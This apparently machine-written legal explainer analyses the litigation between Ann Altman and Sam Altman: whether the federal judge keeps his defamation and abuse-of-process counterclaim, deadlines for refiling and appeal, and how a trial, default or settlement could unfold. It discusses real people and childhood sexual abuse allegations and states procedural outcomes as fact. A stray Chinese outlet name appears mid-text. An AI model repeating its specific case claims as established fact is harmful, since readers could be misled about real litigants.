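In *Carnegie-Mellon University v. Cohill* (1988), the Supreme Court told judges facing this choice to weigh economy, convenience, fairness and comity (respect for state courts' role in deciding state law). It said these factors usually favour dropping the remaining claims when the main ones end early. In *Royal Canin v. Wullschleger* (2025), the Court repeated that a judge should ordinarily leave such claims to the state courts.

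Judge Bluestone's court often does so. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Memorandum and Order* in a suit by Christopher Nasrallah and others dismissed the plaintiffs' only federal claim and declined to keep their state-law claims, dismissing them without prejudice. But the court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, before it had put much work into the case.

The best argument for keeping Sam Altman's counterclaim before Judge Bluestone is judicial economy, because a new judge would have to learn the case from the start. By October the case was 21 months old. Bluestone had already ruled on whether the counterclaim could proceed, and Sam Altman's lawyers had questioned Ann Altman under oath.

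Fairness also favors keeping his counterclaim in this court, though less strongly. She chose this court and lost her suit there through her own refusal, so it would be odd if that also freed her from his claims. On the other hand, a move to state court might give her a protection she may lack in federal court. California and Hawaii both have anti-SLAPP laws, which let people seek early dismissal of weak suits over public speech and recover their legal fees if they succeed. Federal courts disagree about whether to apply such laws.

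Convenience doesn't strongly favor either outcome. Neither sibling lived in Missouri when she sued, but some people who knew the family in Clayton may still live nearby.

Comity favours dismissing the counterclaim, since both of his claims arise under state law and one depends on Missouri's unsettled rules on abuse of process. But that argument is weaker here than in the Nasrallah case, because Ann Altman's claims also arose under state law and the judge had therefore been deciding state-law questions from the start. A Missouri state judge would have no special expertise in California defamation law either.

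On balance, the judge has good grounds to keep the counterclaim, and an appeals court would be unlikely to overrule him whether he keeps or dismisses it. 凤凰网's report that the counterclaim was still proceeding is consistent with this, but it came only a day after the dismissal and does not show that the judge had considered whether to keep it.

If Sam Altman dropped his counterclaim, he could sue in a state court. Section 1367 pauses the deadline for suing while a linked claim is pending and for 30 days afterwards. In *Artis v. District of Columbia* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the deadline is suspended during this period, so he would keep any unused time. For example, if he sued over something his sister posted on September 7, 2024, he would have used six months of California's one-year limit by the time he filed his counterclaim on March 7, 2025. He would have about six months left,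 plus the 30 days.

He would also have to sue in a state whose courts have jurisdiction over her. Hawaii would be the safest choice if she still lives there. California would be harder, because he would have to show that she had directed the posts at California in some way, and his living there would not be enough.

### Could he now sue for malicious prosecution?

When Sam Altman filed his counterclaim, he could not sue for malicious prosecution because his sister's suit had not ended in his favour. It now has, at least for the moment, because Missouri courts generally treat a dismissal with prejudice as a favourable ending, even if no court has decided who was telling the truth. He might have to wait to sue until she can no longer appeal.

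To win a malicious prosecution claim, he would still have to prove that she had no reasonable grounds to sue. If the abuse happened, she did have grounds, so this claim would also depend on whether it happened. There is no report that he has tried to add the claim. He may see little need to, since Judge Bluestone accepted in the March ruling, according to extracts published by The Volokh Conspiracy, that the abuse of process claim overlaps with malicious prosecution.

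### When can she appeal?

Ann Altman probably cannot appeal yet. Federal appeals courts normally hear only final decisions, and under Rule 54(b), an order that ends only some of the claims in a case is not final. The judge can also revise such an order. If the counterclaim is still pending, her 30 days to appeal will not start until the judge resolves the last claim.

The judge can still let her appeal before the counterclaim is decided, by entering a final judgment on her claims alone, if he expressly finds "no just reason for delay". In *Curtiss-Wright v. General Electric* (1980), the Supreme Court said that a pending counterclaim does not rule this out, but that a judge should consider whether the claims are separate enough that an appeals court would not have to decide the same issues twice. The siblings' claims overlap heavily on the facts. But her appeal would mainly concern the refused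 examination, which has little to do with whether she defamed him, so she would have a reasonable argument for an early appeal.

If the October 20 order was final after all, because the judge had also disposed of the counterclaim or made that express finding, the ordinary deadline was November 19, 2026. There is no report that she appealed by then. Missing that date would not necessarily have ended her chances:

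- She could have asked the judge to reconsider within 28 days of the judgment, by November 17. A timely request of that kind delays the start of the 30 days.
- She can ask for extra time until December 21, if she has a good reason for being late.
- Federal rules usually require a judge to record a final judgment in a separate document. If he did not, the 30 days may not begin until 150 days after the order, in March 2027.

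On appeal, the Eighth Circuit would ask whether Judge Bluestone had abused his discretion, not whether it would have made the same decision. If Altman's sister won the appeal, she could pursue her claim again but would still have to prove it.

Which case is tried first could matter a great deal. If a jury heard the counterclaim first and found that the alleged abuse did not happen, that finding would probably bind her in her own suit, even if she later won her appeal. A verdict in her favour might help her much less, because she would bear the burden of proof in her own suit.

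### What would a defamation trial examine?

A trial would probably be the first time that a court heard both siblings' evidence about whether the alleged abuse took place.

Ann Altman could still avoid a trial by winning summary judgment. The Supreme Court held in *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby* (1986) that a judge deciding a defendant's motion must take into account the higher standard of proof for actual malice. Sam Altman would need enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that he had met that standard. His sworn denial alone might not be enough, because it is his account of what happened, not direct evidence of what she believed. But a jury that found she had invented events she claims to remember could infer that she knew her claims were false, so many judges would hesitate to grant summary judgment.

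Neither side could necessarily force the other to come to St. Louis for trial. A federal subpoena can generally require a party to attend only in the state where that person lives or works, or within 100 miles of their home or workplace. Sam Altman would find it hard to win without testifying. If his sister stayed away, his lawyers could play her recorded deposition.

He would find it harder to get a new medical examination of her for this trial, because she no longer has a claim for damages over her psychological condition. He would need to show that her condition matters to the counterclaim, perhaps because it bears on what she believed.

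The judge could ask the jurors to answer separate questions about each post, for example:

1. Was it about Sam Altman?
2. Was it false?
3. Did she know that it was false, or recklessly disregard whether it was?

If the jurors answered yes to the second question and no to the third, he would lose the defamation claim but would still have a finding that the accusation was untrue.

### Does he have a right to a jury?

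The one-dollar request could affect whether a judge or a jury decides the counterclaim. Ann Altman demanded a jury trial in her complaint, and her brother has said he wants a jury's finding. But the Seventh Amendment guarantees a civil jury only where the "value in controversy shall exceed twenty dollars", so either side could argue that Judge Bluestone should try the one-dollar claim himself.

The judge could still use a jury if both sides agreed, or ask one for advice that he would not have to follow. A trial without a jury might suit someone who wants a public answer, because a federal judge who tries a case alone must state what facts he found and why, which jurors don't have to do.

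### What if the case ends without a trial?

Ann Altman could lose by default if she stopped defending the case, or if the judge penalized her with a default for disobeying another order. Her answer to the counterclaim protects her from an automatic default but not from one imposed as a penalty. After a default, the court would treat her brother's factual allegations as admitted, except for the amount of damages. He would get a judgment based on his allegation that her accusations were false, without either sibling having testified at a trial.

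Judges in Connecticut and Texas ruled by default against the broadcaster Alex Jones, who had called the Sandy Hook school shooting a hoax and then failed to hand over evidence when victims' families sued him. The juries decided only how much he owed. There was no real doubt that the shooting happened, but in a dispute between two people about events in a private home, a default would persuade few people who didn't already believe Sam Altman. Under the rules, he could ask the judge to hear evidence before entering judgment.

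A settlement would probably leave the question open too. Parties who settle often say that neither admits anything. If she withdrew her accusations as part of a deal, some people would believe the retraction and others would think he had pressured her into it. He might also want her to promise not to repeat them, but Missouri's 2025 ban on enforcing nondisclosure agreements in childhood sexual abuse cases could make that promise unenforceable. It is unclear whether the ban would cover an agreement that settled only his counterclaim.

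Rule 68 also gives her an unusual way to put pressure on him, because it lets a party defending a claim offer to accept a judgment on stated terms. She could offer one dollar plus the court costs so far, and state that she admits nothing. If he refused and then won exactly one dollar at trial, he would have to pay the court costs she ran up after the offer, though not normally her lawyers' fees. If he accepted, he would get all the money he asked for, but no finding about whether she told the truth. But she may not want any judgment against her, since TMZ reported in August that she still insists her accusations are true.
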